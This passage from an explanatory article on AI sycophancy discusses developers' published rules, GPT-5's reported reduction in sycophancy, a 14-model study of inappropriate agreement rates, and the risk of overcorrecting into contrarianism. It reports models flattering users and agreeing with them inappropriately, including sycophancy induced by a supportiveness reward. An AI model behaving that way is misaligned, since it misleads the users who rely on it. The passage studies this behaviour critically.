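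A model can instead give everyone the same answer, setting out several positions. It does not need to know who is asking, so this approach gives it no extra opportunity to flatter. The answer is longer, however, and may be less useful to someone who wanted help arguing for one side.

### What developers publish about sycophancy

OpenAI and Anthropic have each written rules against sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave, says that the assistant should not flatter users or agree with them all the time. Under the spec, the facts in an answer should stay the same however the user words the question, and someone who asks for criticism should get it. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the values and character the company wants Claude to have, asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", and not to flatter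 users or try to increase their reliance on it.

Such rules describe how a company wants its models to behave, but their effect on actual behavior depends on how training uses them. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' training experiment, using a judge with criteria for supportiveness made a model more sycophantic, although nobody had asked for flattery.

In the system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI said that it had scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward during training, a method similar to the penalties that researchers have proposed. It reported that sycophantic answers on its own test fell from 14.5 per cent with GPT-4o to under 6 per cent. Early measurements in real use showed falls of 69 per cent for free users and 75 per cent for paying users. OpenAI produced these figures itself, and outsiders cannot repeat the measurements on users' conversations.

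Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared 14 models from different companies, though they worked at Meta, which makes two of them. Without a profile, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent, with some Claude models among the lowest. On average, models agreed inappropriately 34 per cent of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14 per cent with those who seemed open to it. These rates don't describe current everyday use, because the messages were written to provoke agreement and the newest models tested, such as Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.2, are no longer their makers' latest.

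### Too much disagreement

A model that contradicts everyone would get a perfect score on a test that counts only undue agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues treat a strong challenge to a valid claim as a separate error, but none of the claims in their test messages is labeled "valid". A near-zero rate of undue agreement may therefore reflect either good judgment or a habit of objecting.

A correction for sycophancy may improve a model's judgment or just make it contrary. Fein and colleagues' test of reward models can distinguish the two because the user sometimes suggests the right answer. A model that has only learned to resist suggestions would do better when the user is wrong and worse when the user is right. Chat models could be tested in the same way, with equal numbers of true and false claims.

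Personal advice is harder to test because it often has no correct answer to compare with. Users may also object to a model that flatters them less. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, many people complained that they missed the older model, and OpenAI restored it for paying users within days. Some may have missed the flattery, while others may have missed a warmth that didn't require the model to agree with them.
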